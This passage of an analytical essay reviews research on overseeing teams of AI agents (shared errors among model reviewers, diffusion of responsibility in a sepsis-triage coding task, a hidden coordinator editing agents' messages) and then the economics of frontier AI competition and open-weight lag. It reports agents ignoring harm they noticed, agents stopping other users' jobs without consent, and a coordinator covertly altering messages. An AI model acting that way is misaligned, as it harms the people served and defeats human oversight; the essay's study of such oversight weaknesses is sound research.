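independent judges. Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. By the same formula, even a thousand such judges would be worth less than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of the pairs, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

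The task makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be reasonable readings. But on the sentence pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones. Kohli estimated that groups of ten people were worth between four and six.

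Buying reviewers from different companies seems an obvious remedy, but it does less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two reviewers. If they wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

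Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families (a family is one developer's line of models). On a measure that reads a model's internal activity instead of its written answer, the correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. For two reviewers that each err 10% of the time, the formula gives joint error rates of 4.2% and 3.3%, so using a reviewer from another family would lower the rate by about one percentage point. If that reviewer erred 15% of the time, the rate would be 4.3%, which removes the advantage. The observed rates of joint error were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and another way of reading the internal activity reversed the order. A reviewer's accuracy therefore matters to a buyer at least as much as who made it.

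Testing reviewers in pairs can also understate how often every member of a group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading may explain some of the 17. Still, one would expect this pattern if all current models fail on a few problems for a common reason.

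### A vote and an objection

These results count more against voting than against Drexler's scheme. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the majority was wrong, it had usually outvoted a model with the right answer.

Drexler wants critics, and a single critic can be enough if it can demonstrate the fault. A test that makes a program crash is convincing however many reviewers approved the program. When faults can be demonstrated like this, a group could be very safe even if most members share a blind spot, as long as one member usually notices the fault. The same group would be much less useful for judging a legal opinion or a forecast, because nobody can tell straight away which dissenter is right.

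An overseer without an answer key can detect some shared errors by checking whether models contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which an overseer cannot tell apart from agreement on the truth.

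*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that agents tended to seek agreement by averaging expert and non-expert opinions. This hurt their performance but also made the team harder for a hostile member to mislead.

### Copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model also tend to react alike to the same news. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) had people and agents choose routes in a simulation. After a warning about what other drivers would do, agents that shared a model kept avoiding the less crowded road. People's choices varied more. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than an hour per journey, and none of the agents did.

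Designers can reduce this without changing the model. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents each had to choose between two services or wait. To finish all eight jobs, at least six agents had to choose one service and at least two the other. With two models, Sol and Gemini, groups did markedly better when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall. This supports Drexler's advice to give components different information. However, a different input only helps copies act differently, and would not help reviewers find a fault that the model lacks the knowledge to recognise.

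### Everyone's job and one agent's job

A reviewer can also notice a fault and do nothing about it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in teams of cooperative agents. In the main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of the cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The two goals conflict by design. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treats no one else, the average cost is $1,445 per patient.

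The experimenters gave this job either to one agent or to a team with a project manager and eight coders. The manager, acting as coordinator, divided the program into eight modules and assigned one to each coder. All the agents in a run used the same Claude model, and the experimenters compared five models, running each about 30 times in each arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

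A second task was to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which half were misinformation and the misinformation attracted more readers. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a team of copies of a model will behave on a task is therefore hard to predict from how the model behaves alone or how the team behaves on a different task.

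Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than the single agent. Some agents saw the harm but said that somebody else should deal with it, or argued that it didn't need fixing. When the researchers accounted for the recorded behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to four. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that share could be due to chance. The sepsis result is consistent with diffusion of responsibility but does not prove it, because the experimenters observed the behaviours rather than assigning them.

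The experimenters then tried to close the gap. Their most direct test of Drexler's idea was to add review, by separate reviewers for each coder, by the coders themselves reviewing one another, or by the manager. They told some reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. They also tried telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem it saw, and telling coders to report problems to the manager. None of these changes reliably helped.

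Two other measures worked better. In one, the manager named one of the eight coders as safety lead, who was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety document for the team before dividing the work. The table shows each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team in percentage points, averaged across the models. The score for the first task is the share of sepsis cases caught, and the score for the second is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

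| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News program |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Document and lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |

With only a safety lead added, the agents did as well as a single agent on the sepsis task, but the lead made almost no difference on the second task. Naming a lead is therefore less dependable than the sepsis result suggests. The combination helped on both tasks. Results also varied by model. On the sepsis task, a group chat improved Mythos Preview's result by 54 points but did not improve Opus 4.6's, which may mean that more capable models can sort out responsibility among themselves once they can talk.

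The most interesting result is that giving all eight coders the duty and the tools to fix the program worked less well than giving the job to one of them. Every team consisted of copies of one Claude model, so the reviewers had the same blind spots as the coders. The experiment shows that adding more copies as reviewers is a weak check. Reviewers built on a different model might do better, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test any.

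### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

The members of those teams shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people and have to share something, in *Worse Together*. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. In each scenario, they compared a single coordinator serving all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The agents could exchange messages in some teams but not in others.

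In one setting, between four and 16 researchers shared a budget for overnight computing that was too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team that could exchange messages and 7% for a team that could not. Agents in larger teams were less likely to act, something like diffusion of responsibility. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. Agents that did act sometimes harmed other users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank another user's job without consent about four to seven times per run, according to a Claude model that judged the transcripts. Opus 5 agents never did this.

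Unlike the team members, the coordinator received every request at once, so it could identify the most important jobs and drop the rest. This was efficient, but it also let one agent decide whose work would not get done.

Paliskara and colleagues found that teams could recover much of the loss, and sometimes all of it, while each user kept a separate agent. What worked depended on the setting:

- **Computing budget.** They added a leader with no jobs of its own. Some leaders had sole control of the tools that change jobs, while others could only give advice. Both kinds improved on the leaderless team at every size. When told to rank jobs by value, both even beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight.
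- **Software release.** Four users competed to get repairs into a program before a deadline. With Opus 5, a leader and a clear order of priority raised the team from 81% of the best possible value to 97%, against 92% for the coordinator. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a leader.
- **Clinic.** Agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar. Three instructions, including one not to fob off an urgent patient with an alternative to a visit that day, raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3% success. The coordinator's ordinary score was 84.3%.
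- **Group orders.** Agents shared a food order or a booking, and often completed it before they had read a message with another user's request. Letting only a leader complete the order hardly helped. A rule in the software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, while simply running them again rescued 46%.

The last three settings show that a team may need a rule more than it needs a leader. In the first, an advisory leader improved the result without holding any other agent's permissions. Part of its success may come from the instruction to rank jobs by value, which was close to what the experimenters measured. The experimenters also warn that when agents from different owners meet by chance, there may be nobody who can appoint a leader or set rules.

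### A coordinator that nobody sees

The workers in these experiments knew who, if anyone, was in charge. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, tested the effect of hiding the coordinator. In 365 runs, groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents worked under a visible leader, under a hidden coordinator or as equals. The hidden coordinator edited the group's discussion and sent it back as a "team policy" update, while the other four believed all members were equal. Half the groups also received long ethical instructions. In one task, an automated building made increasingly cruel demands of its residents. In the other, the group reviewed a software plan with three planted errors.

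Each agent could speak publicly or write private notes. Fukui combined the share of private notes with counts of certain words into a "dissociation index". Among groups with the ethical instructions, this index was almost one standard deviation higher under a hidden coordinator than under a visible leader. The hidden coordinators used 44% of their actions to write private notes, compared with 11% for their workers and about 22% for visible leaders. Fukui concludes that hidden authority distorts the agents' internal state, especially the coordinator's.

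This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The hidden coordinator was told that members did not know it existed and could not directly see its statements, so it had little reason to speak in public. Its private notes may only show that it understood its role. The index also rises when agents use more protective words, although the paper treats a lack of such words as a danger sign. Nobody checked whether the word counts measure what their names suggest. Fukui acknowledges that the comparison between coordinators and workers was not part of the original plan and needs repeating.

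The review task gave no sign of harm. Every group found at least one planted error, and almost every group found all three. This is weak evidence, because the task was too easy to reveal differences between the groups, and the scoring program also counted errors as found in all 60 runs where the plan had no planted errors. Because the results come from a single model, we can't tell which would hold for others. In a small pilot, Llama 3.3 70B found far fewer errors than Claude did.

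In a minor check that bears more directly on a dominant coordinator, Fukui searched the workers' public and private text for signs that they had noticed the hidden coordinator, and found none after discarding false alarms. The coordinator's edits reached the workers under a neutral label, which they accepted. Nobody had asked them to look for interference, and the coordinator was not trying to harm them. But workers cannot check a coordinator if they don't know that it exists or that it has changed their messages. Keeping an untouched copy of the messages would be an easy safeguard.

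### Who should check the coordinator

Kim, Gu and colleagues found lower error amplification in centralised teams, which suggests that a coordinator can be a useful check on its workers. Checking the coordinator is harder. *Aligning AI Teams* and *Worse Together* both favour clear responsibility for the whole job. This seems to give designers a reason to strengthen the coordinator, because a coordinator that is responsible for safety will need to see everything and be able to overrule any other agent.

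But the experiments don't show that the coordinator needs that authority. The safety lead was one of the coders, and reporting problems to the manager did not reliably help. In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals for clients, some of whom wanted help with something unethical, such as evading sanctions. Srinivasan and colleagues added an ethics lead who had authority over the team but was outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, this alone made the proposals more ethical than a single agent's, as judged by another Claude model. The separation of powers that Ruan proposes therefore looks compatible with clear responsibility, as long as one agent holds each power.

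In the sepsis experiment, the manager chose the safety lead and wrote the safety document. That is harmless if the manager is honest and merely inattentive to the whole, but a coordinator with bad goals could choose a lead that would not object, or leave the relevant danger out of the document. The customer or the designer would have to appoint the lead instead. A lead that can change any file is also another attractive target for an attacker. Giving the lead only the power to block the finished product might be enough and would be safer, although Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this.

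None of the three experiments included a coordinator that was trying to deceive anyone. They are evidence about carelessness and poor coordination, and Drexler's claim that collusion is fragile still rests on reasoning about how systems are designed. That reasoning is reasonable for diverse components with no memory and opposed objectives, but it is much weaker if the coordinator, its workers and its reviewers are all copies of one model.

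A customer who wants a different reviewer must also be able to buy one. If one developer's models were far ahead of all others, the customer would have to choose between a reviewer that shares the coordinator's blind spots and one too weak to follow the coordinator's work.

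## Whether competition keeps capability spread among developers

In late 2026, several developers sold models of similar ability, so customers could choose among coordinators and reviewers. But AI has some features that have produced monopolies in other industries, and Drexler acknowledged that fast progress with private tools might put one group far ahead.

### Why the market might tip towards one developer

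A foundation model is a large general model on which companies build many products. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) find significant economies of scale in the market for these models, meaning that a developer's average cost falls as it serves more customers. A developer has to pay for chips, data and researchers before it sells anything, but then another copy of the model costs almost nothing, and each query costs only the computation needed to answer it. The paper also finds economies of scope, because one model can do many kinds of work.

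If training costs *F*, the developer answers *Q* queries, and running the model costs *c* per query, the average cost is

*F*/*Q* + *c*.

Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion training equally good models. One answers a trillion queries and the other 100 billion, so training costs $0.01 per query for the first and $0.10 for the second. Running the model adds $0.02 per query for both, which brings their total costs to $0.03 and $0.12. At a price of $0.05 per query, the larger company makes a profit of $20 billion and the smaller one loses $7 billion.

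The same figures give a rough limit on the number of developers. At a price of $0.05, each query contributes $0.03 towards training, so a developer needs about 333 billion queries to break even. A market of 1.1 trillion queries could support three developers of equal size but not four. For a market of *M* queries at price *p*, the limit is

*M*(*p* − *c*)/*F*.

Forethought's condition for a second developer, that AGI earn more than twice what it costs to train, is this calculation for two firms. By the same calculation, rising training costs do not necessarily reduce the number of developers. If training becomes ten times as expensive and customers spend ten times as much, the maximum number of developers stays the same.

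Money may not be enough to enter the market, because advanced chips are scarce. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) compare the two companies' chips by performance and number produced. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is behind on both, and multiplying performance by number gives it roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing capacity. Export controls keep Huawei from catching up by the usual means. Scarcity also favours developers that already have contracts for chips over newcomers.

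A developer with many users can also learn from them. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed developers could pull clearly ahead of open-weight ones in one technical area, potentially by training directly on user feedback. A company that runs its own model can see which answers people use and which they reject, while one that publishes its weights learns much less because most use happens on other people's computers. If feedback improves the model and a better model attracts more users, a small lead could grow until one company had nearly the whole market. Economists call this tipping, and Korinek and Vipra discuss it as a danger to competition.

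They also discuss vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, such as the data centres, the model and the product. This matters for coordinators because a company that owns both a coordinator and one of the models it can call has a reason to send work to its own model even when a rival's would do better.

A firm that controls data can keep its power even when models compete. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans separates the market for AI predictions from the markets for training data and for input data, the information a model needs about a specific case. A hospital could choose among four excellent diagnostic models and still depend on the one firm that stored its patients' records. A coordinator that held years of a customer's history would have similar power over that customer.

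### What holds a monopoly back

Economies of scale had not produced a monopoly by late 2026. In the journal version of their paper, Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2025 that the technology had led to fierce competition among the leading companies, and that concentration might increase later. Interconnects counts about four substantive suppliers of closed models and a far more crowded field of open-weight developers. Investors can also keep a smaller company alive for years. In the example, they might cover its $7 billion loss in the hope that its next model will be the best.

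Changing suppliers is fairly easy. Customers mostly send a model text and get text back, so a program written for one model often works with another after some changes to its instructions. A router can even choose a model for each query. Easy switching limits what suppliers can charge, but it doesn't protect weaker suppliers, because customers can leave them as easily as they can leave the leader. Switching becomes harder once an agent has stored memories, permissions and working habits that don't move with the customer.

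Open-weight models put a stronger limit on prices, because nobody can withdraw a model that others have downloaded. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model was three points behind the best closed one and cost 60% as much. The four highest-ranked models were closed, and the next four were open. A company that needs only capability a few months behind the best can therefore choose among several suppliers or run an open model itself.

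The leaders still earn a lot from work that only their newest models can do. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up". Once open models can do a task, they make it much cheaper, while closed models move on to more valuable tasks. In the earlier routing example, the large model's owner did only the hardest tenth of the tasks but received most of the money. Open models would keep that owner from charging a high price for the other nine tenths.

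Imitation weakens the advantage of scale. A follower knows which methods worked, can hire people who used them, and can train its model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Suppose a follower can match the $10 billion model for $1 billion. If it serves 100 billion queries, its training cost is $0.01 per query, the same as the leader's if the leader serves a trillion. A follower with a tenth of the customers could then compete on price.

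However, governments and leading developers can make imitation harder. Parekh says Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones by using smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models. In November 2026, Washington and the American laboratories moved to block all three. Parekh illustrates the effect with a projection in which the American lead grows from between three and six months to nine months. Models released by early December provide little evidence for or against this projection, because their developers did most of the training before the restrictions.

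Open weights also depend on someone being willing to pay for models that others may use freely. Interconnects calls their long-term future "more of an economics question rather than an ability one". They also depend on remaining legal. Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a combined index of AI tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best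 closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The delay was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, and will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model. A fair comparison over time therefore has to measure each model's delay at release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi line, was 95 days behind in 2026. These figures show no steady trend.

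Delays are longer for some abilities. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's collection of its research findings, puts the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed models in October 2026. In earlier tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

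| Source and date | What it measured | Delay of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | about 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
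| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | about 3 months |

The general indices give the shortest delays, possibly because open-weight developers concentrate on the best-known tests, in which case the three-month figure understates how far behind they are. The two cybersecurity results used different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened again during 2026.

A model half a year behind the best can still be very capable. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Having the best model matters little for work like this once many people have one that is good enough. Such widespread capability should reassure people worried about monopoly, but it also creates the kind of danger that made Bostrom want central enforcement.

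Computing capacity is much less evenly spread than model quality. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing. Its capacity is about 7% of that of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

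This compares two sites rather than two countries, and a developer can use several data centres. Still, Kimi's delay was only three months. A large disadvantage in computing has so far left the followers' published models only modestly behind, presumably because the followers used their chips efficiently and learned from the leaders. The disadvantage would matter more if laboratories used most of their computing to run AI systems as researchers, because a laboratory with 14 times the capacity could then run 14 times as many.

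### Models that nobody outside can use

All the delays in the table compare released models. Developers also have finished models that they have not released, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier in private. If a closed developer keeps a model to itself for *h* months before release, and an open developer does so for *j* months, the delay between the two achievements is

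public delay + *h* − *j*.

Suppose the public delay is three months, and the closed developer waits four months to release its model while the open one waits one. The real delay is then six months. If both waited equally long, the public delay would match the real delay between the two developers, but it would still understate the leader's advantage over everyone who has to wait for a release.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that developers can run their models with far more computing power than a customer can buy, perhaps 10,000 times as much by his loose estimate. A developer could therefore do things that its customers could not, even with identical models. Davidson and colleagues count this kind of exclusive access among the conditions for a coup, and public rankings can't show it.

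### What a delay of three months is worth

The importance of a delay depends on how fast the leader is moving. If capability doubles every *D* months, a follower that is *L* months behind faces a leader that is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

If capability doubles every six months, a developer three months behind the leader trails it by a factor of about 1.4. If the doubling time falls to three months and the delay stays the same, the factor rises to 2. A chart of delays would show a flat line even though the gap in capability had grown. To keep the factor at 1.4, the follower would have to cut its delay to six weeks.

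Mozilla's figures allow a check with real data. They track the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. For closed models this length doubled every 5.5 months, so open models' measured delay of 4.4 months means that closed models could manage tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. When the best closed model in the comparison could manage tasks of about 12 hours, an open one could manage about seven.

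The length doubled faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months. That projection is unreliable, because a developer can improve quickly by copying others only while it is behind them.

Between October 2025 and December 2026, open-weight models stayed about three or four months behind the best closed models on general indices, though the comparison is rough because the indices differ. If progress in the closed models sped up during that time, the same delay meant a larger gap in capability.

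### Whether AI-assisted research widens a lead

A developer whose AI helps build the next model could turn a small lead into a large one. Hanson thinks this is unlikely because most innovations are small and others can copy them. The best public evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that Anthropic had never shown outsiders in such detail.

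METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined test results for released and unreleased models along with records of computing and staff.

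Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. That explanation no longer fitted after METR added the recent internal models. An outside observer would therefore have missed part of the acceleration as well as part of the lead.

The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports that the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easier to automate and score than the choice of a research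 direction.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. If AI assistance is the main cause, a lead in AI helps a developer gain its next lead faster.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. The company may simply have adopted large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar amount. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, which makes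 them a less obvious explanation for Anthropic's.

On this account, one company found a valuable method, led for about a year, and lost its advantage when a rival caught up, which is how Hanson would expect competition to work. The account fits METR's doubts about late 2025 better than the most recent months, for which METR saw evidence it could not publish. The two explanations could both be partly right, since the new training method may have started the acceleration and AI assistance may have continued it.

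OpenAI's data concern an earlier stage of development, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss, expressed as the logarithm of a quantity called perplexity, for 13 models tested on part of its own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and by 14% a year after it.

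gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, proposes a less dramatic cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied ordinary human research and unused computing capacity together. In that case, the steep line is a backlog clearing, and the pace should slow down again.

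Two years of progress at the earlier pace would lower the loss by 0.044, while nine months at the new pace lower it by about 0.117. A backlog at the old rate would therefore explain less than half of the fall. But the old rate includes the years in which OpenAI was stuck, so the normal pace may have been higher, and the unused computing capacity would also increase the share that a backlog could explain. It will take another year of results to tell whether this is a backlog or a lasting acceleration.

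In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore have an ordinary loss curve and still be pulling ahead of its competitors. Two companies' losses are also comparable only if both measure them on the same text.

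Whether a lead widens depends on the leader's speed relative to its closest rivals, which none of these studies measures. Suppose two developers both double their capability every six months and are three months apart, so the leader is half a doubling ahead. The leader then starts doubling every three months, while the follower's pace stays the same. After a year, the leader has gained four doublings and the follower two. The lead has grown to 2.5 doublings, a factor of about 5.7.

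Raschka's method would put the follower 7.5 months behind at that point, because the leader passed the follower's present level 7.5 months earlier. But the follower would need 15 months at its own pace to reach the leader's present level. Measuring the delay by looking back underestimates this time whenever the leader is improving faster than the follower.

The outcome depends on how soon the follower also speeds up. If it too began to double every three months, but three months later than the leader, it would stay three months behind and the factor would settle at 2. If it began doing so only at the end of the year, it would stay 7.5 months behind, at a factor of about 5.7. Followers can speed up by using the leader's released models for their own research, and open-weight developers can use one another's. They are at a disadvantage in computing power and in the months before the leader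 releases a model. Anthropic evidently thinks that knowledge of its methods would help them, since it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative and said the redactions were intended to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The evidence fits a small group of leaders better than a single one. OpenAI and Anthropic have each shown signs of acceleration, and within about two years each has overtaken the other. Developers with much less computing power may fall behind both. Customers would then still be able to choose among the most capable coordinators and reviewers, but from perhaps four companies. Open-weight models would be a cheaper but increasingly limited alternative.

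### What competition law can do

US law prohibits a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, such as contracts that shut out rivals, but it does not prohibit monopoly itself. A developer that gained a monopoly because its average cost was lowest, or because its AI made its researchers faster, might break no law. No court or regulator had broken up a leading AI developer by late 2026.

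In the closest American case, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search. In September 2025 he barred Google from exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine and its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser. The order therefore covered two things that affect competition in AI, distribution and data from users, but did not address the cost of training a model or the supply of chips.

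Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the investments of Amazon and Google in Anthropic. In 2024 and 2025 it decided that none of them qualified for investigation under its merger rules. A cloud company can have considerable influence over a developer that depends on it for computing, even if it doesn't buy the developer, so rules written for takeovers may miss this kind of concentration.

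Breaking up a dominant developer would raise costs if economies of scale are as large as Korinek and Vipra think. In the earlier example, two companies that each answered half a trillion queries would together spend $20 billion on training, while one company would spend $10 billion. In industries of this kind, such as electricity networks, governments often regulate the single supplier's prices and make it serve everyone on equal terms. For a dominant coordinator, equal terms could include a duty not to favour its owner's models. Capability would stay concentrated, but the owner would have less freedom to use it against customers and rivals.

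The law is stricter about agreements between competitors. Companies that jointly limit what they sell usually raise prices, so courts are very suspicious of such agreements. Developers that agreed to delay their strongest models for safety would also be limiting supply. A court might accept their reason, but they couldn't be certain of that when they made the agreement.

Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that may carry less legal risk. Each laboratory would individually adopt common limits, based on loss and other measures, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. A company is generally free to make such a decision alone, but each has much more reason to stop if the others stop too, and promises that depend on one another start to resemble an agreement. Publishing loss curves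 would let the companies check that everyone was keeping to the limits. Members of a price cartel also need to watch one another, which is why competition authorities distrust exchanges of commercial information.

A legislature could remove the problem by setting the limits itself, since companies would then be following a law rather than an agreement among themselves. It could also exempt safety agreements from competition law while keeping the ban on discussing prices and customers. Either approach would need care, because established developers might ask for safety rules that newcomers could not afford to meet.

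Limits of this kind could also change who leads. If the closed developers paused for three months and everyone else continued, open-weight developers who were three months behind would catch up. The leaders would probably demand that the limits apply to their followers too, but if everyone had to stop at the same level of capability, the followers could still reach it, and the gap would narrow during the pause. An agreement that looked like a cartel might therefore spread capability more widely, as long as the leaders did not use the pause to improve their models in ways the limits failed to measure.
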